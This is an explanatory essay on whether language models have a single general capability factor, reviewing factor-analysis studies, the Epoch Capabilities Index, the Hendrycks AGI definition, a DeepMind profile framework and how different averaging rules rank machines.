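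Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they move in perfect step. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports that people's scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average.

A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. In the simplest model, person *i*'s score on test *j* is

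$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j\, g_i + e_{ij}$$

Here *g*ᵢ is the person's general ability, and λⱼ is the test's loading, or how strongly the test depends on that ability. *e*ᵢⱼ is the part of the score specific to the test, such as the effect of practice at throwing or a lucky guess. Ability and scores are measured in standard deviations above or below the average.

Nobody can observe *g*, but the model makes a prediction about something people can observe. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings:

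$$r_{jk} = \lambda_j \lambda_k \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda_1^2 = \frac{r_{12}\, r_{13}}{r_{23}}$$

Suppose 1,000 adults fill in blanks, label photographs and throw balls at a target. In this invented example, the correlations are 0.56 between language and images, 0.24 between language and throwing, and 0.21 between images and throwing. The squared loading for language is 0.56 × 0.24 / 0.21 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. The same method gives 0.7 for images and 0.3 for throwing.

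A squared loading is the share of a test's variation that the general factor explains. In the example, that share is 64 percent for language, 49 percent for images and 9 percent for throwing, an average of 41 percent. In real batteries of mental tests, the general factor explains 40 to 50 percent of the variation. Someone whose general ability is two standard deviations above average is expected to score 1.6 standard deviations above average at filling in blanks but only 0.6 above average at throwing.

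Three tests aren't enough to check the model, because some set of loadings fits almost any three positive correlations. Four tests give six correlations but only four loadings, so the model can fail to fit. If the fourth test were catching, also with a loading of 0.3, the model would predict a correlation of 0.09 between throwing and catching. If the actual correlation were 0.6, the model would need a second factor for physical skill.

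Even a model that fits well doesn't prove that *g* is a single ability in the mind. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reviews the rival explanations. In one, which goes back to Godfrey Thomson in 1916, each test draws on many small mental processes, and tests correlate because they share some of them. If the mind had 100 unrelated processes of equal importance and each test used a random 50, two tests would share about 25, half of what each one uses. Their scores would then correlate at about 0.5, close to the correlation seen in real tests, even with no general ability. Another theory is that abilities help one another grow during childhood, as when reading improves vocabulary.

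A general factor also describes how test-takers differ from one another, not how well they perform. If everyone's scores fell by half, the correlations would stay the same. A strong general factor in machines would therefore not show that the machines were near human level.

### Language models as test-takers

Ilić and Gignac applied this method to language models instead of people. In March 2024 they downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Removing near-copies left 591. Their 12 tests included WinoGrande, HellaSwag and exam questions in mathematics, history, law and medicine. The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, well above the figure for people. The squared loadings on the general factor added up to 7.87, so that factor explained 7.87 / 12, or 65.6 percent, of the variation.

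A single factor did not fit the scores well, so Ilić and Gignac added a smaller one for reading and knowledge. They think the general factor is so strong partly because luck affects the scores less when tests are long (the median is 300 questions) and models don't get tired. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63.

An earlier study found that language models' abilities were less unified. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: comprehension, predicting text and reasoning. These explained 33, 31 and 17 percent of the variation, or 82 percent in total (the separate figures are rounded).

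The text-prediction factor is close to what a raw fill-in-the-blank test measures, and its correlation with the reasoning factor was only 0.22. With so few models, the true correlation could be zero. Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better but predict text worse. This is another reason not to use raw prediction as a milestone, although 29 models are very few for 27 tasks and the three-factor model fitted poorly.

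*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses a related method, principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the largest possible share of the variation, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of the rest, and so on. For 77 models and eight tests, the first sum, or component, captured nearly 80 percent of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97 percent. Ruan and colleagues used the components to predict accurately, from the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5, how well GPT-4 would do on tasks that take many steps.

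Newer studies find that one dimension dominates. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts its share at 75 percent. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts it at almost 70 percent and finds up to three dimensions larger than chance would produce. Krakauer found the highest share, 90 percent, but used only five tests.

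| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% by one |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% by one, about 97% by three |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by one |

The shares are only roughly comparable, because the studies used different methods and tests. A high share can also result from a flaw in the tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* interprets its 75 percent as evidence of a general capability, but also as a sign that many popular benchmarks measure much the same thing.

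### The Epoch Capabilities Index

These studies need models that have taken the same tests, and few have. Old models never took the new tests, and developers no longer bother to run new models on the old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by adapting item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Their formula for the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

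$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. If α is 1, a model with a capability of 2 scores 73 percent on a benchmark of difficulty 1 and 27 percent on one of difficulty 3.

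A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests. The researchers chose the difficulty of WinoGrande as the scale's zero. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

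Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI reports that the index has since grown to include 41 benchmarks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026.

Ho and colleagues compared the combined score with METR's time horizon, which is based on how long people need for the tasks a model can complete. The score predicted 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 percent for individual benchmarks with enough data.

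Ho and colleagues admit that one number can't capture everything a model can do. Several Claude models did better than the formula predicted on programming and worse on a test that uses pictures, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on that test. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index score even if it is very good in its own field.

The order of the models on the scale is more trustworthy than the distances between them. Epoch AI says that a gain of 10 points is, in theory, equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that the size of each step depends on the assumptions of the statistical model, much as going from an IQ of 115 to 130 is not really the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. If the researchers replaced their S-shaped curve with another rising curve, the models might stay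 in much the same order while the gaps between them changed. The index is therefore better evidence that one model is ahead of another than that progress has sped up or slowed down.

### Whether the factor is only size

The formula for correlations applies to any common cause, not just a mental ability. If a model's size correlates at 0.9 with its score on each of two tests that otherwise have nothing in common, the tests will correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A researcher who ignores size will then find a strong general factor.

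Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that this has happened. In people, no single known quantity predicts ability as well as size does in language models. Kearns built a statistical model in which size contributes to several separate abilities, which produce the scores. It fitted a large collection of results better than ordinary factor analysis did, after adjusting for the number of adjustable quantities. It had no dominant factor.

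Other studies partly support this. Ruan and colleagues found that, within each family of models, the first component rises linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, which explains less than a third of its variation. But the number of parameters is an incomplete measure of scale because it leaves out the amount of training text, which also affects performance.

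Time has a similar effect, since newer models are better at almost everything. When Krakauer compared each model only with what was normal for its release date, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. The share also seemed to shrink over time, from 92 percent among eight models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 percent among the four newest models, though with so few models the drop may not be real.

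The factor can still be meaningful even if size drives it. If extra computing power makes a model better at everything, including tasks its developers never considered, the model has gained what deserves to be called general ability. The more serious concern is that models may improve only at what developers train them for, and that developers may train them for everything on the list. Most models also learn from overlapping web text, so a subject that the web covers well will be easy for all of them.

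Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls these two possibilities a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. In the contingent world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

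The evidence is mixed. In another analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. This small difference fits the deep world. However, the models differed widely in age and training, which probably inflates both figures.

But the essay also found a second component, on which Claude models scored highest. They were good at multi-step tasks on a computer and comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on programming, and the skill apparently didn't carry over fully to mathematics, whereas in a deep world it would have. The second component was barely larger than chance would produce, so this is weak evidence.

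The essay suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and is absent from the training data, then checking whether its scores correlate with the general dimension. Throwing unfamiliar objects would be a good candidate.

### Adding robot tasks

The tests behind these factors are mostly text-based. Ilić and Gignac avoided calling their factor "artificial general intelligence" partly because none of the 12 tests measured spatial ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) sorts the benchmarks in Epoch's index into coding, mathematics, agentic tasks (those that take many steps), knowledge and writing, with no category for robotics.

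Adding a task that no model can do doesn't change the general factor, because every model scores zero and scores that don't vary can't correlate with scores on other tasks. A general factor can therefore look strong even when every model lacks the same important ability.

If some models can do the task, the result depends on how many such tasks the researchers add. Suppose ten text tests correlate at 0.8 with one another, robot tasks also correlate at 0.8 with one another, and every robot task correlates at 0.2 with every text test.

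| Tests in the analysis | First component (%) | Second component (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten text tests | 82 | 2 |
| Ten text tests and one throwing test | 75 | 9 |
| Ten text tests and ten robot tasks | 51 | 31 |

In the second row, the first component gives the throwing test just over a quarter of the weight of each text test, or less than 3 percent of the total, so a model that could not throw would lose almost none of its score. In the third row, the second component separates physical skill from skill with text, so one dimension is clearly not enough. All three rows use the same models and differ only in the choice of tests.

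There are too few real results to tell which row is most accurate. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks below Claude Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis' general index but well above it at controlling the company's simulated humanoid. But robot scores have also risen with text scores, as they did for Astra on the Ember-0 robot tasks. Researchers would need to test dozens of models on the same robot to estimate a correlation.

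### Ten abilities at 10 percent each

Factor analysis calculates each test's weight from the correlations between test scores. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) instead chose the abilities and weights in advance. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult.

Their list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analysis of human test scores. The theory has general ability at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and narrow ones such as mentally rotating a shape at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues gave ten broad abilities 10 points each and graded two OpenAI models.

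| Ability, out of 10 points | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

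The total doubled, but neither model could store new long-term memories. A person who meets a colleague on Monday knows her name on Tuesday, but these models kept nothing from one conversation to the next. GPT-5 also scored 0 out of 4 for avoiding made-up facts, which counts as part of memory retrieval.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers often hide such weaknesses with workarounds. A model that can't remember a project can reread all the documents each time, and one that recalls facts badly can search the web. These workarounds make a system more useful, but when a job takes weeks, rereading requires a lot of computation and becomes unreliable.

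Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left physical skill out of the score because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and motors. The closest thing to throwing is a speed test that involves drawing circles with a mouse. A machine that filled in blanks, labelled photographs and threw balls as well as people do would be sure of very few points. Even full marks for reading, writing and visual perception would earn it only 14 points out of 100.

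One weakness of the scheme is that it is based on a theory of human abilities. Ilić and Gignac sorted their tests into four abilities from the same theory and expected to find a factor for each. Apart from the general factor, they found only one, which combined two of the four abilities. The ten categories may therefore be a sensible checklist but not the natural divisions of a machine's abilities.

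The grading also relies on judgment. Hendrycks and colleagues offer descriptions and sample questions rather than a fixed test set, and they expect different graders to reach different totals. This makes the score harder to game but harder to reproduce. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite this work among existing efforts, which they say don't cover all of human cognition and lack reliable comparisons with people.

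### A profile instead of a total

Eight of the ten faculties in the DeepMind framework of March 2026 are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Generation includes movement as well as speech and text, so a throwing test could fall under it.

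Testers would report the percentage of people the system outperforms on each of the ten faculties, without adding the results together. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

One of their suggested milestones is a system that scores above the median person on all ten faculties. Few people would meet this standard. If people's scores follow bell curves and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, only one person in 11 would score above the median on all ten, and if the faculties were unrelated, only one in 1,024 would. A machine could therefore fail this standard and still have a more even profile than most adults.

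The framework assesses a whole system, including its tools. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the same model may therefore count as more intelligent with better software around it, which is awkward because a person doesn't become more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The surrounding software can make a large difference, as memory settings do to ARC-AGI-3 scores.

The paper's three profiles describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues were still working with academic researchers on tests good enough to profile real ones.

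### How the averaging rule decides the verdict

Anyone who does want a total has to choose how to calculate it. The two most common rules are the arithmetic mean, which adds *n* scores and divides by *n*, and the geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the *n*th root:

$$A = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n}{n} \qquad\qquad G = \sqrt[n]{x_1 \times x_2 \times \dots \times x_n}$$

A third option is to report only the lowest score. The rules can put the same machines in opposite orders:

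| Machine | Language | Images | Throwing | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arms | 100 | 100 | 0 | 67 | 0 | 0 |
| Clumsy | 90 | 80 | 25 | 65 | 56 | 25 |
| Even | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

In an arithmetic mean, strengths fully make up for weaknesses. Ten extra points for language cancel out ten lost points for throwing, whether the throwing score falls from 90 to 80 or from 10 to 0. Hendrycks and colleagues' total works this way. They point out that a system with no long-term memory could score 90 percent and still be badly impaired.

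With the geometric mean, strengths only partly make up for weaknesses. Doubling one score cancels out halving another, but no score can make up for a zero. This suits jobs that need every ability at once, such as clearing a table by throwing the rubbish into the bin on request, because a robot that understands the request perfectly but can't throw won't clear anything. If only the lowest score counts, strengths don't make up for weaknesses at all, and a machine can improve greatly at language without changing its result.

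The geometric mean works badly when any score is at or near zero. With it, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score 0 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, which would hide all the progress between them. It is also very sensitive to luck. If the armless machine got a crude catapult and hit the target once in 20 throws, its throwing score would rise from 0 to 5. Its arithmetic mean would rise by less than two points, but its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 37.

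The weight given to each test matters as much as the rule for combining them. The ADeLe Team, who propose a different way of evaluating AI, object that an overall score depends on an arbitrary mix of test questions, while people use general-purpose systems for an ever wider range of tasks. A law firm could sensibly give ball-throwing no weight, and a warehouse could give it half the total weight.

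The arithmetic mean is the least suitable of the three rules for a claim about general capability, because a machine can average a high score while failing one kind of task entirely. Requiring a minimum score on every test would fit the claim better. Testers could set each minimum at, say, the score that nine out of ten untrained adults reach, and require enough throws that one lucky hit could not decide the result.
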